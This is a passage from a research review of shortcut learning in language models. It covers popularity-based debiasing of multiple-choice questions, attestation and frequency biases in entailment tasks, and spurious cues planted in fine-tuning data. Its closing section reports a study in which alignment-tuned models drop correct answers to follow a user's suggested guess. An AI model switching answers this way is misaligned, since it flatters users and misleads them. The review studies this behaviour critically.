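| A | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.268 | 0.221 | 0.230 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.523 | 0.270 | 0.264 |
| C (right) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.722 | 0.298 | 0.284 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.682 | 0.211 | 0.222 |

The example calculates b from three numbers. The first is the popularity of the model's choice divided by the average popularity, 0.92 / 0.5675 = 1.62. The second is the model's confidence, 0.40. The third is 1 divided by the variance of the four popularity scores, about 19.9. Their average is 7.32, and multiplying it by a constant of 0.1 gives b = 0.732. Most of b comes from the third number, which doesn't depend on the model's answer.

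Multiplying each probability by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the reweighted column. C now has the highest probability. The final step moves all four values toward 0.25 to make the model less confident:

final = γ × reweighted + (1 − γ)/4

In the example, γ = 1 − 0.732 × 0.40 = 0.707. The full method also multiplies the subtracted term by a factor that measures how unevenly popularity is distributed over the options. The example sets this factor to 1, but the formula gives about 0.05 for these numbers, so the real reduction in confidence would be much smaller. The answer is the same either way, because this step never changes which option comes first.

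The correction doesn't use information about which option is correct. If A were correct and the numbers stayed the same, PopDebias would still switch from A to the wrong answer, C.

### Where the gains come from

For the four models that Abdallah and colleagues examine most closely, PopDebias raised accuracy in the MuSiQue trap by 20.7 to 34.1 points. But a model can get every trap question right without reading it, by always choosing the least popular option. PopDebias moves models toward that choice, so a large gain doesn't show that the method has removed a bias.

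This is clearest in the weakest models. Falcon-7B rose from 26.1% to 77.0%. Its original answers were little better than guesses, so the extra 51 points must have come mainly from the popularity scores. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had the largest gain, from 31.1% to 85.2%. It had given its chosen option an average probability of only 0.33, so a modest adjustment to the weights was enough to change many answers. Gemma-2-9B was far more confident, at 0.83, and reached only 54.3%.

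The main version of PopDebias replaces the simple formula for b with a small statistical model that predicts how much more popular the language model's choice is than the right answer. This statistical model is fitted on questions with known answers, 10% of the data by default. The description of the method doesn't specify which of the six conditions these questions come from, which is an important omission. If they are trap questions, fitting teaches the correction that the least popular option is right. If they are a mixture, the correction may still learn to recognize a trap, because its inputs include the variance and maximum of the popularity scores.

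PopDebias raised average accuracy in the reverse condition by 2.5 points instead of lowering it, and Abdallah and colleagues argue that this shows it adapts to the question. The result is not good evidence for that, because many questions in the reverse condition were baseline questions, where the right answer was not always the most popular option. PopDebias raised baseline accuracy by 7.2 points. Right answers in PopMCQ tend to be obscure even when the wrong options are random, so a correction that favors obscure names can help on baseline questions too.

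A fair test would have the correct answer fall at each popularity rank equally often and calibrate PopDebias on the same mixture. No rule based on popularity rank alone could then exceed 25% accuracy. If PopDebias still raised accuracy, the models must have been giving famous options too much weight.

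## Remembered statements and word frequency in inference tasks

Unlike the HANS sentences about unnamed lawyers and doctors, most ordinary text names real people and places. A model may answer "yes" because it remembers the hypothesis, regardless of the premise. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this attestation bias. It also describes a relative frequency bias, where a model answers "yes" because the hypothesis uses a more common phrase than the premise. The paper traces both biases to pretraining, since models without instruction tuning have them too.

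### What each bias predicts

A statement is attested if a model's training text contains it in some form. McKenna and colleagues define attestation bias as a model's over-reliance on its memory of such statements. The more likely a hypothesis is to appear in the training text, the more likely the model is to affirm it, regardless of the premise. They can't search the training text of most models, so they ask the model whether the hypothesis alone is true, false or unknown, and count "true" as attested. This method doesn't distinguish remembered facts from confident guesses.

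For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" implies "Geysers are found in New Zealand", and a model that merely remembers the second sentence correctly answers "yes". But "Google owns YouTube" does not imply "Google bought YouTube", because Google could have built it. Google did buy YouTube, so a model with this bias wrongly answers "yes".

The relative frequency bias is the rule "answer yes if, ignoring names, the event or relation in the premise is rarer in the training text than the one in the hypothesis". McKenna and colleagues estimate the frequencies from Google's phrase counts for books from 1950 to 2019, and discard the one-third of pairs with the closest frequencies. The rule correctly predicts that "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" implies "Whiskey contains alcohol", since "contains" is the more common phrase.

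The rule often works because specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they imply. Anyone who sprints also runs, and "sprint" is the rarer verb. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, checked this with WordNet, a database of word meanings. General verbs such as "talk" were on average about three times as frequent as the specific verbs that imply them, such as "whisper". The rule fails when the specific word is the more common one. Killing someone implies harming them, but "killed" is much more common than "harmed".

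### Replacing the premise

McKenna and colleagues tested LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, which had only been pretrained, and GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), which also had instruction tuning and training on human feedback. Each prompt included four worked examples with short explanations. The main test set, Levy/Holt, has 1,784 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair contain the same two names or nouns, joined by different verb phrases, and one sentence implies the other but not the reverse. Half the correct answers are "yes".

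The first experiment replaced the verb phrase in every premise with a random one that fits the same types of names. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", doesn't. The hypothesis is as familiar as before, but the right answer is now "no". The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers from GPT-3.5.

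| Premise | Hypothesis attested | Hypothesis not attested |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.6 | 63.6 |
| Random | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| Random, with an instruction to ignore whether statements are true | 39.0 | 17.6 |

With random premises, GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely to answer "yes" when the hypothesis was attested. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. GPT-3.5 still used the premise, since replacing it lowered the rate of "yes" answers by 36 points for attested hypotheses and 45 points for the others. The instruction to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped.

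Some of those "yes" answers were correct. McKenna and colleagues checked the random premises by hand and found that 9.6% did imply the hypothesis. These chance entailments may be more common among attested hypotheses, because a broad truth follows from many premises. In the extreme case, if half the hypotheses were attested and all the chance entailments were in that half, they could explain 19 points of GPT-3.5's "yes" rate on attested hypotheses, most of the 22.5-point gap. The comparison can't rule this out, because the attested and unattested groups contain different hypotheses.

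### Replacing the names

The second experiment kept the verb phrases but changed the names, so the statements became unfamiliar while the correct answers stayed the same. "India exports tons of rice" implies "India exports rice", and the same holds for any other place and food. One version used placeholders such as "location X" and "food Y". The other two used real names of the same type, one drawing from the rarest 5% in a large news collection and the other from the most common 5%.

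The first number in each cell below is the percentage of "yes" answers when the premise implies the hypothesis. The second is the percentage when it doesn't, calculated from the precision McKenna and colleagues report.

| Names | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68 / 34 | 92 / 56 | 76 / 28 |
| Placeholders | 67 / 30 | 76 / 41 | 51 / 13 |
| Rare names | 64 / 36 | 67 / 35 | 59 / 26 |
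| Common names | 54 / 26 | 55 / 25 | 52 / 22 |

When common names replaced the original ones, the share of pairs to which GPT-3.5 answered "yes" fell from 74% to 40%, but its accuracy fell only from 68% to 65%. The original names had mainly made it more likely to answer "yes", whether or not that was correct. PaLM's accuracy fell further, from 74% to 65%.

All three models recognized fewer implications with common names than with rare ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more often something appears in a model's training data, the worse the model is at drawing new inferences about it. A model trained on a lot of text about Helsinki may reject "Helsinki exports Granny Smith" because the claim conflicts with what it has memorized. This would be the same bias in the opposite direction.

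The effect was less consistent on RTE-1, an older inference set with more varied sentences. Common names lowered GPT-3.5's rate of "yes" answers to implied hypotheses from 96.5% to 80.5%, but lowered the rates for PaLM and LLaMA by two percentage points or less.

### Pairs that agree or conflict with a bias

McKenna and colleagues then split the original pairs by whether each bias predicts the right answer. They score models by a rescaled area under the precision-recall curve rather than by accuracy. This area measures how well a model's confidence separates "yes" pairs from "no" pairs, and the score runs from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect separation.

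| Test set and model | Attestation agrees | Attestation conflicts | Frequency agrees | Frequency conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy/Holt, LLaMA | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| Levy/Holt, GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| Levy/Holt, PaLM | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |
| RTE-1, LLaMA | 62.1 | 37.4 | 55.5 | 51.7 |
| RTE-1, GPT-3.5 | 84.6 | 47.5 | 77.6 | 43.4 |
| RTE-1, PaLM | 87.1 | 83.4 | 87.5 | 81.0 |

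On Levy/Holt, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing when attestation pointed to the wrong answer. Memory can't explain the whole gap, because the same split still gave gaps of 18 points for LLaMA, 12 for PaLM and 48 for GPT-3.5 when placeholders left almost nothing to remember. The frequency bias may explain some of the remaining gap, since a statement with a common, general verb is more likely to be true.

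Placeholders had the opposite effect on the frequency bias, widening its average gap on Levy/Holt from 10 to 16 points. McKenna and colleagues suggest that models rely more on the verbs when they can't use memory. Word overlap could be involved too. When the premise is "India exports tons of rice" and the hypothesis is "India exports rice", the hypothesis has the more common phrase, but all its words also appear in the premise, so both cues favor "yes". Overlap is less of a problem when the premise has a random verb phrase, because it then shares few words with the hypothesis beyond the placeholders. In that test, the models were still 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "yes" when the hypothesis had the more common phrase.

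McKenna and colleagues also tested GPT-4, using a majority vote of the other three models to decide which hypotheses were attested. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85.1 when attestation agreed with the right answer and 67.6 when it conflicted. Always answering "yes" would score 70.3 and 62.0 in the same two cases.

### The older hypothesis-only cue

Researchers already knew that a model could often do well on inference without the premise. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) trained classifiers on hypotheses alone. On six of ten datasets, they clearly beat always choosing the most common label, because the wording and grammar of the hypotheses correlated with the labels, as the word "never" does in MNLI.

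Replacing crowdworkers with language models doesn't remove this cue. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), three language models rewrote part of SNLI, and BERT classifiers that saw only the new hypotheses were right 86% to 96% of the time. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaced every premise with "Something is happening" to measure the cue's effect on a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on both premises and hypotheses. The model was 23.3 points more accurate on hypotheses with giveaway wording than on those without it, where it did worse than chance.

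A model learns the hypothesis-only cue from labeled examples and can apply it to a sentence about an event that never happened, whereas attestation bias arises without labeled examples but depends on the particular fact. Changing the names in a sentence can separate the two cues. For example, replacing "New Zealand" with "Belgium" in the geyser sentence makes it false but leaves its grammar and nearly all its words intact. A random premise can't separate them, because neither cue depends on the premise. McKenna and colleagues suspect that the 2018 classifiers may also have used some remembered facts.

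### Tuning on false statements

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, tried to reduce attestation bias with training examples that a model can't answer from memory. They started from NewsSpike, a collection of news articles in which different sources report the same events. A parser extracted verb phrases, the names they connect, and the type of each name, such as person or location. Phrases that occur with the same names often describe the same event, so they used these patterns to find rules such as "person X was assassinated in location Y" implies "person X died in location Y". They made negative examples by substituting other phrases that take the same types of names.

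The program then filled the rules with random names. One resulting pair has "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" as the premise and "Steve Jobs died in London" as the hypothesis. Both sentences are false, but the first implies the second, so the right answer is "yes". Cheng, Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 5,500 positive and 5,500 negative examples and measured the bias on Levy/Holt with random premises:

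attestation bias = P("yes" | hypothesis attested) − P("yes" | hypothesis not attested)

The models were compared at an accuracy of 50%. Every correct answer in this test is "no", so at that accuracy each model answers "yes" to half the pairs. A model therefore can't lower its score just by answering "no" more often.

The last two columns of the table give the area under the precision-recall curve, without rescaling, on Levy/Holt pairs with common names swapped in. Guessing would score about 50.

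| Model | Bias before tuning | Bias with step-by-step prompting | Bias after tuning | Common names, before | Common names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 | 61.0 | 68.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 | 59.1 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 69.6 | 76.7 |

Tuning cut the bias by more than half in every model. Asking the untuned models to reason step by step also reduced it, but lowered their Levy/Holt scores, both with the original names and with common ones. With the original names, tuning raised the scores by 0.1 to 6.8 points. On SNLI, whose sentences rarely name anyone, no score changed by more than a point.

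The tuning pairs have the same form as the Levy/Holt pairs, with two names joined by a verb phrase, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the format. Cheng, Li and colleagues compared the tuned models with prompted ones. A comparison with models tuned on the same rules but with the original names would show how much the false statements contributed.

### A stronger frequency cue in the new data

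In the study that included the WordNet check, Cheng, Wang and Steedman found a strong frequency cue in the data from Cheng, Li and colleagues, who had described it a few months earlier as free of the artifacts in human-written inference sets. The hypothesis's verbs were on average 5.8 times as frequent as the premise's in the positive examples and less than a third as frequent in the negative ones. In MNLI, the differences are only about 5% either way.

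Models tuned on this data relied more on the cue. The table gives the area under the curve on Levy/Holt, split by whether frequency predicts the right answer.

| Model | Frequency agrees, before | Frequency agrees, after | Frequency conflicts, before | Frequency conflicts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
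| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

The three smaller models improved by 7 to 18 points on pairs that agree with the frequency rule, and hardly at all on pairs that conflict with it. McKenna and colleagues counted 972 Levy/Holt pairs of the first kind and only 220 of the second, so a model can raise its overall score by following the rule. Changing the names doesn't reveal this, because the verbs stay the same. The higher scores with common names may therefore come partly from the frequency cue. The lower attestation bias is separate evidence that the models relied less on memory.

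Cheng, Wang and Steedman see some value in the frequency cue because it teaches a model that specific statements imply general ones. A model that had learned this from what the verbs mean should also recognize implications where the specific verb is more common than the general one, but these models did not improve on such pairs.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Searches found no attestation-bias scores for the leading models of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from syllogisms, where a model may accept a conclusion because it is true, even if it doesn't follow from the premises. For instance, if everything with an engine needs oil and cars need oil, it doesn't follow that cars have engines, although they do.

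*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* measured the gap in accuracy between syllogisms where logic and believability agree and those where they conflict. The gap was below 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, and about 8 points for DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi-K2. It was 32 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 47 for Llama 3.2 3B.

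The large gaps are hard to interpret. Half of the 160 syllogisms use invented words, and the study counts their conclusions as unbelievable. According to its labels, 58 of the 78 conflicting syllogisms are valid and 64 of the 82 agreeing ones are invalid. A model that rejected every syllogism would therefore show a gap of 52 points without considering believability. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid syllogisms. The small gaps are more convincing, because those four models got at least 97.5% of the conflicting syllogisms right.

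Smaller models still have trouble. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on this problem, found that believability strongly affected Qwen 3 4B's judgments, though it warns that the competition's measure is noisy on small samples. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably help. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model reasoned step by step and still accepted an invalid syllogism with the conclusion "No birds are cows".

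As with word overlap, good results on syllogisms may not carry over to ordinary text. McKenna and colleagues were more concerned about everyday uses, such as answering questions from a company's rulebook, where a model might answer from its training data instead of the rulebook.

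## Why fine-tuning passes a cue from the data to the model

Models without instruction tuning also have attestation bias, so not every shortcut comes from tuning data. But tuning data can create shortcuts too, because the training loss rewards any feature that helps predict the answer. A cue is often easier to compute than the meaning of the text, and few training examples contradict it, so the model learns the cue. Each step of this argument can fail, and a small example with exact numbers helps show when.

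### A cue that is right 90% of the time

Suppose a model has to answer "yes" or "no" and can use two features. The meaning of the text always points to the right answer, and the cue does so in 90% of the training examples. The model gives the meaning a weight m and the cue a weight c. The right answer then scores m + c when the cue is right and m − c when it is wrong. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, turns a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The probability of a wrong answer is therefore

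E₁ = 1/(1 + e^(m + c)) when the cue is right

E₂ = 1/(1 + e^(m − c)) when the cue is wrong

The loss is the same as for a language model, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. The push on each weight is

meaning: 0.9 E₁ + 0.1 E₂

cue: 0.9 E₁ − 0.1 E₂

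| Situation | m | c | Push on meaning | Push on cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Only the meaning learned | 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| Only the cue learned | 0 | 2.2 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Cue learned first, then the meaning | 4 | 2.2 | 0.016 | −0.012 |
| Later in training | 4 | 1.1 | 0.011 | 0 |

At the start, the push on the cue is 80% as strong as the push on the meaning. If the model learns the meaning first, it makes few errors, so the push on the cue shrinks to about a twenty-eighth of its starting value. If it learns the cue first, the push on the meaning falls from 0.50 to 0.18, because the model already does well on nine out of ten examples.

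When the model learns the meaning after the cue, the push on the cue turns negative, but it doesn't drive the weight back to zero. The two terms cancel once E₂ is nine times E₁, which for large m happens at c = ½ ln 9, or about 1.1. The cue then no longer decides any training answer, since 4 − 1.1 is well above zero. But if the model detects the meaning of an unfamiliar sentence at only a quarter of the usual strength, the meaning contributes 1.0 and the cue 1.1, so the model gets the answer wrong when the two disagree. Something like this may explain why Joshi and colleagues' RoBERTa-large depended on overlap far more visibly on HANS than on ordinary MNLI pairs.

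### Varying the share of affected examples

The example assumes that the target is a single word. If the target also includes the working, a cue that predicts only the final answer reduces the loss very little. An experiment in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this matters.

The researchers planted nine patterns in training data for mathematics, answering questions about a document, and following instructions with constraints. Each pattern appeared in either 10% or 90% of the examples. They trained three instruction-tuned Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on this data. Besides supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they used two methods that also learn from bad responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative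 to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each response.

The table gives the three models' average accuracy in percent on a wider range of questions than they saw in training. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy when 10% of examples were affected, and the second is the accuracy when 90% were.

| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
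|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: the solution contains a common word | 55.1 / 56.7 | 77.5 / 78.1 | 80.2 / 80.7 |
| Mathematics: the answer is between 1 and 5 | 53.8 / 64.3 | 78.7 / 77.9 | 80.0 / 75.1 |
| Document: the answer contains a common word | 46.6 / 46.9 | 30.5 / 30.7 | 31.1 / 30.6 |
| Document: the answer contains a date | 39.9 / 42.3 | 31.1 / 30.2 | 30.4 / 31.7 |
| Document: the answer is in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 / 32.0 | 30.5 / 30.1 | 30.2 / 29.0 |
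| Document: the right response is "no answer" | 46.5 / 10.8 | 30.9 / 28.4 | 30.7 / 20.0 |
| Instructions: the response uses a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 / 32.9 | 40.1 / 37.1 | 38.4 / 39.9 |

On the other two instruction tasks, no average exceeded 14%, and SFT scored zero throughout, so those results say little about the patterns.

Most of the patterns did no harm, and under SFT some of them hardly count as spurious cues, because SFT trains only on good responses. If all of those responses contain a date, the model may learn to mention dates, but the date doesn't help it choose between a right answer and a wrong one. DPO and KTO also train on bad responses without the date, yet the scores of those models barely changed either.

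The answer's location in the passage is a real cue, because it tells the model where to look. Shuieh and colleagues found that SFT accuracy fell from 43.9% to 32.0% with this cue. If answers are spread evenly over the test passages and the model stopped finding those in the first 30%, its accuracy would fall to about 31%, close to the measured figure. The larger loss with "no answer" has a simpler cause, since a model trained on the same response nine times out of ten learns to give it.

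Restricting math answers to small numbers raised the SFT score by more than 10 points. In one training example, a girl has 20 baseball cards left, and the question adds an instruction to divide the result by 20. The target solution works through every step before reaching 1. Guessing a number from 1 to 5 would help the model predict only the last few characters, so nearly all of the loss still trains it to do the arithmetic.

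Shuieh and colleagues conclude that SFT suits questions about documents and preference methods suit mathematics, but the methods didn't get equal training. SFT used three passes through the data and a learning rate four to seven times as high as DPO and KTO, which used one pass. The smaller changes under DPO and KTO may reflect less training. The study also had no version of the data without the pattern, so the comparison doesn't show any harm already present at 10%.

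### Whether the cue is easier to learn

The worked example can also show the effect of ease. Suppose the pretrained model registers the meaning only a fifth as strongly as the cue. The push on the meaning's weight is then a fifth as strong, and each change in that weight moves the score a fifth as much. At the start of training, the cue's influence on the answer grows 20 times as fast as the meaning's (0.40 against 0.02).

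Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, looked for this difference in LCQMC, a set of 238,766 Chinese question pairs for paraphrase identification. They called a word "biased" if it occurred in at least three pairs and at least 80% of those pairs had the same label. About 41% of the training pairs contained such a word. When they put these pairs first in training, the loss of all three models they tested fell faster than with a random order. When they put the pairs last, the loss fell more slowly until the models reached them.

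The biased words also mattered for the models' answers. Du, Yan and colleagues used LIME, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, and found that biased words were far more likely than randomly chosen words to be among the four biggest contributors.

These results fit the claim that cues are easy to learn, but the definition of a biased word is loose. If both labels are equally common, a word that occurs exactly three times has a one-in-four chance of having the same label every time. The pairs with biased words may also be easier for other reasons. A stronger test would plant an artificial cue in randomly chosen pairs, so that the pairs with and without it were equally difficult.

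### What a pretrained model already prefers

A pretrained model may also represent the meaning more strongly than the cue. It would then start near the second row of the first table, where the cue can gain little.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured such preferences by prompting GPT-3 models with 16 labeled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one set, every example was either a positive film review labeled 1 or a negative restaurant review labeled 0. The models then labeled 1,200 new texts on which the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. The labels were only "0" and "1", so nothing in the prompt named the task.

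Both models they tested strongly preferred sentiment to features such as length, punctuation or the presence of the word "food". So the claim that a shallow cue is easier seems to be wrong for sentiment, at least for these models. Consistent with this, Ravuru and Srivastava found no cue that their models used in sentiment analysis.

The results were different for natural language inference. The table shows how often each model followed the other feature instead of entailment on MNLI. The first model, davinci, was only pretrained, while text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned.

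| Feature competing with entailment | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 69.5 | 39.2 |
| Government text or fiction | 87.9 | 28.7 |
| Government text or telephone conversation | 89.1 | 39.5 |
| Whether the hypothesis is longer or shorter than the premise | 52.3 | 27.3 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9 | 34.7 |

Instruction tuning apparently moved the model toward entailment, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Si and colleagues suggest that tuning may have exposed the model to similar tasks. But a tuned model could be better at recognizing entailment prompts and still answer "yes" too often on HANS, as Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM did, because recognizing the task doesn't require judging entailment without using word overlap. The tuned and untuned models also differ in their pretraining data, so tuning may not explain the whole change. And no weights changed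 during the test, so it measures a model's initial bias rather than what fine-tuning would teach it.

### How much the exceptions count

In the worked example, suppose the cue is right in a share a of the training examples and the model has learned only the cue. The remaining push to learn the meaning is 2a(1 − a), which is 0.18 when the cue is right 90% of the time, 0.020 at 99% and 0.002 at 99.9%. When the cue is rarely wrong, the model gains almost nothing from learning the meaning.

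Rare exceptions still affect training more than their number suggests. They supply half of that push, however few they are, because the model gets each of them badly wrong. This may help explain why RoBERTa-large succeeds on the overlap part of HANS even though MNLI contains few counterexamples. But a large model can also memorize the exceptions one by one, which removes the loss on them without teaching the model what they have in common.

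Adding exceptions to a prompt reduces a model's reliance on a cue less than one might expect. Si and colleagues changed half of the 16 examples in the prompt so that the cue gave the wrong label and only the task's usual feature gave the right one. Across inference, question answering and toxic comment detection, davinci then followed the usual feature 52.4% of the time, up from 39.5%, and the tuned model did so 68.5% of the time, up from 59.1%.

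### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

If the argument holds, fine-tuning on a newly invented cue should create a new shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this with facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to. They gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern, defined by the order of parts of speech. All the patterns expressed a vague association so that the wording wouldn't reveal the type of fact. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples.

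The table shows the 13-billion-parameter Instruct model's accuracy in percent. "Own pattern" means the pattern paired with that type of fact in training, and "other pattern" means one paired with a different type. The examples are variants of the pattern for countries.

| Wording | Example | Own pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 94 | 40 |
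| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | "a fundamental association exists between" | 84 | 50 |

With the training wording, changing the pattern lowered the scores of the three Instruct models by 41 to 54 points and those of the three base models by 45 to 57 points. Neither size nor earlier instruction tuning prevented a model from learning the association.

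It's less clear that the association was a shortcut. The wording is deliberately vague, so only the pattern indicates which fact should complete the sentence. In one example from Shaib and colleagues, the United Kingdom appears in the pattern for countries. The expected completion was "London", but the model wrote "England". Nothing else in the sentence indicates a capital, and in training this pattern had been completed with a country. The test therefore marked the model wrong for applying the association the researchers had trained it on.

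Shaib and colleagues also argue that grammar can override meaning, since models did as well with antonyms as with synonyms. But one antonym example, "lack a superficial detachment", is a double negative that still suggests a connection. The models lost nearly all their accuracy when random words filled the same grammatical pattern, so they must have used some of the actual words too.

They then looked for the same effect in models already trained on FLAN. When they replaced words in the prompt template with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on Sentiment140, a set of short messages labeled by sentiment, was 85% for familiar templates and 48% for unfamiliar ones. However, they counted a template as familiar for a given message if the model had answered correctly with it, and unfamiliar otherwise. A prompt that already failed is likely to fail again when reworded, so this method would produce a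 gap even in a model with no shortcut.

### Surnames that predict birthplaces

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, varied the strength of the correlation between surnames and personal attributes. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ; otherwise, the program chose it at random. They trained models with about 100 million to 1 billion parameters on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers. Some questions were about unknown people, and the target answer to those was "I don't know".

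As ρ rose from 0 to 0.9, the models more often gave unknown people the attribute that was associated with their surname. They also refused fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly, and larger models did no better.

In a closer analysis, one medium-sized model almost never gave a wrong answer about a known person, but it lost accuracy by saying "I don't know" too often. The model therefore used the surname to fill gaps in its knowledge without replacing facts it had learned, so the surname was more like a default than a shortcut. This still caused errors, because the model should have refused to answer questions about unknown people.

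Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts labels from the similarity between examples. In part of their artificial data, 99% of the labels follow a pattern, and in the rest the labels are random. Under certain conditions, a model that generalizes well becomes confident wherever the pattern holds, even about examples it has never seen. A model can avoid this by treating every training example as a separate case, but then it can't generalize at all. The theorem supports the claim that training rewards any predictive feature. It doesn't cover a choice between a cue and a better feature, because the data contains no better feature.

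In the main experiment, the correlation is in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data, so the results can't show which stage matters. A smaller experiment in the appendix planted a cue in the fine-tuning data alone. One fixed question template became increasingly common in questions about unknown people, while questions about known people used all templates equally often, so the template predicted "I don't know". As this correlation grew stronger, the model answered fewer questions about known people correctly and refused fewer questions about unknown people. Both changes would make sense if the model had begun to refuse based on the template. Splitting the results by template would test this explanation.

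### What would show that the tuning data is responsible

To attribute a shortcut to tuning data, a researcher needs to tune two copies of the same pretrained model on datasets that differ only in how well the cue predicts the answer. If the copy tuned on the stronger cue relies on it more in tests where the cue is wrong, the data caused the difference. The researcher needs to repeat the tuning several times on each dataset, because McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 BERT models varied widely even after training on identical data.

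For word overlap, Zhang and Pavlick's experiment comes closest to showing that fine-tuning passes a cue from the data to the model. Their synthetic data consistently hurt Llama-2-7B's performance on HANS only when they had selected the data so that overlap perfectly predicted the label. Shuieh and colleagues' test of answer location and Wang and colleagues' template experiment are also designed to show this effect. Shaib and colleagues planted their patterns only in the fine-tuning data, but they did not compare their model with one tuned on the same facts with the patterns shuffled. The researchers strengthened or invented the cue in every case, so none of these experiments measures how much an ordinary dataset, with its cues at their natural strength, adds to a model's reliance on them.

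Comparing a base model with its tuned version is easier, but it identifies only the stage of training at which a bias appears. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for five model families. The cues were in the prompt and included a user's guess at the answer, an irrelevant fact, an invented earlier assistant reply, and worked examples in which a surface feature was paired with one answer letter.

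The table covers questions that a model answered correctly without the cue. Each percentage is the number of times the model switched to the answer the cue suggested, divided by the number of times it either switched to that answer or kept the right one. The percentages are calculated from Gupta and colleagues' counts.

| Family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% (11 of 3,173) | 47% (5,953 of 12,686) |
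| Gemma-2-9B | 1.6% (62 of 3,987) | 32% (5,222 of 16,458) |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% (95 of 1,437) | 50% (5,626 of 11,290) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.6% (280 of 3,707) | 65% (7,146 of 11,046) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% (5,580 of 10,248) | 24% (3,677 of 15,583) |

The worked examples with a surface feature most closely resemble a cue in training data. In one version of this test, the tuned Llama model followed the feature in 863 of 1,430 cases, and the base model followed it in none of 750.

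Some of the base models' apparent resistance to cues may come from trouble with the format. A model that answered "A" to every question would keep the right answer whenever that was "A", and would almost never seem to follow a cue. The Llama base model had only a quarter as many usable cases as the tuned one, so it was evidently much worse at answering the questions.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cues in the models' internal activations. For each type of cue, they calculated the average difference in activations between cases where the tuned model followed the cue and cases where it didn't. They used this difference to predict whether the model would follow the cue on datasets they had left out. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a case where the model followed the cue ranks above one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the tuned models averaged between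 0.69 and 0.82. Subtracting the difference from the activations corrected 7% to 20% of the errors the cues caused, compared with less than 5% for a random change of the same size.

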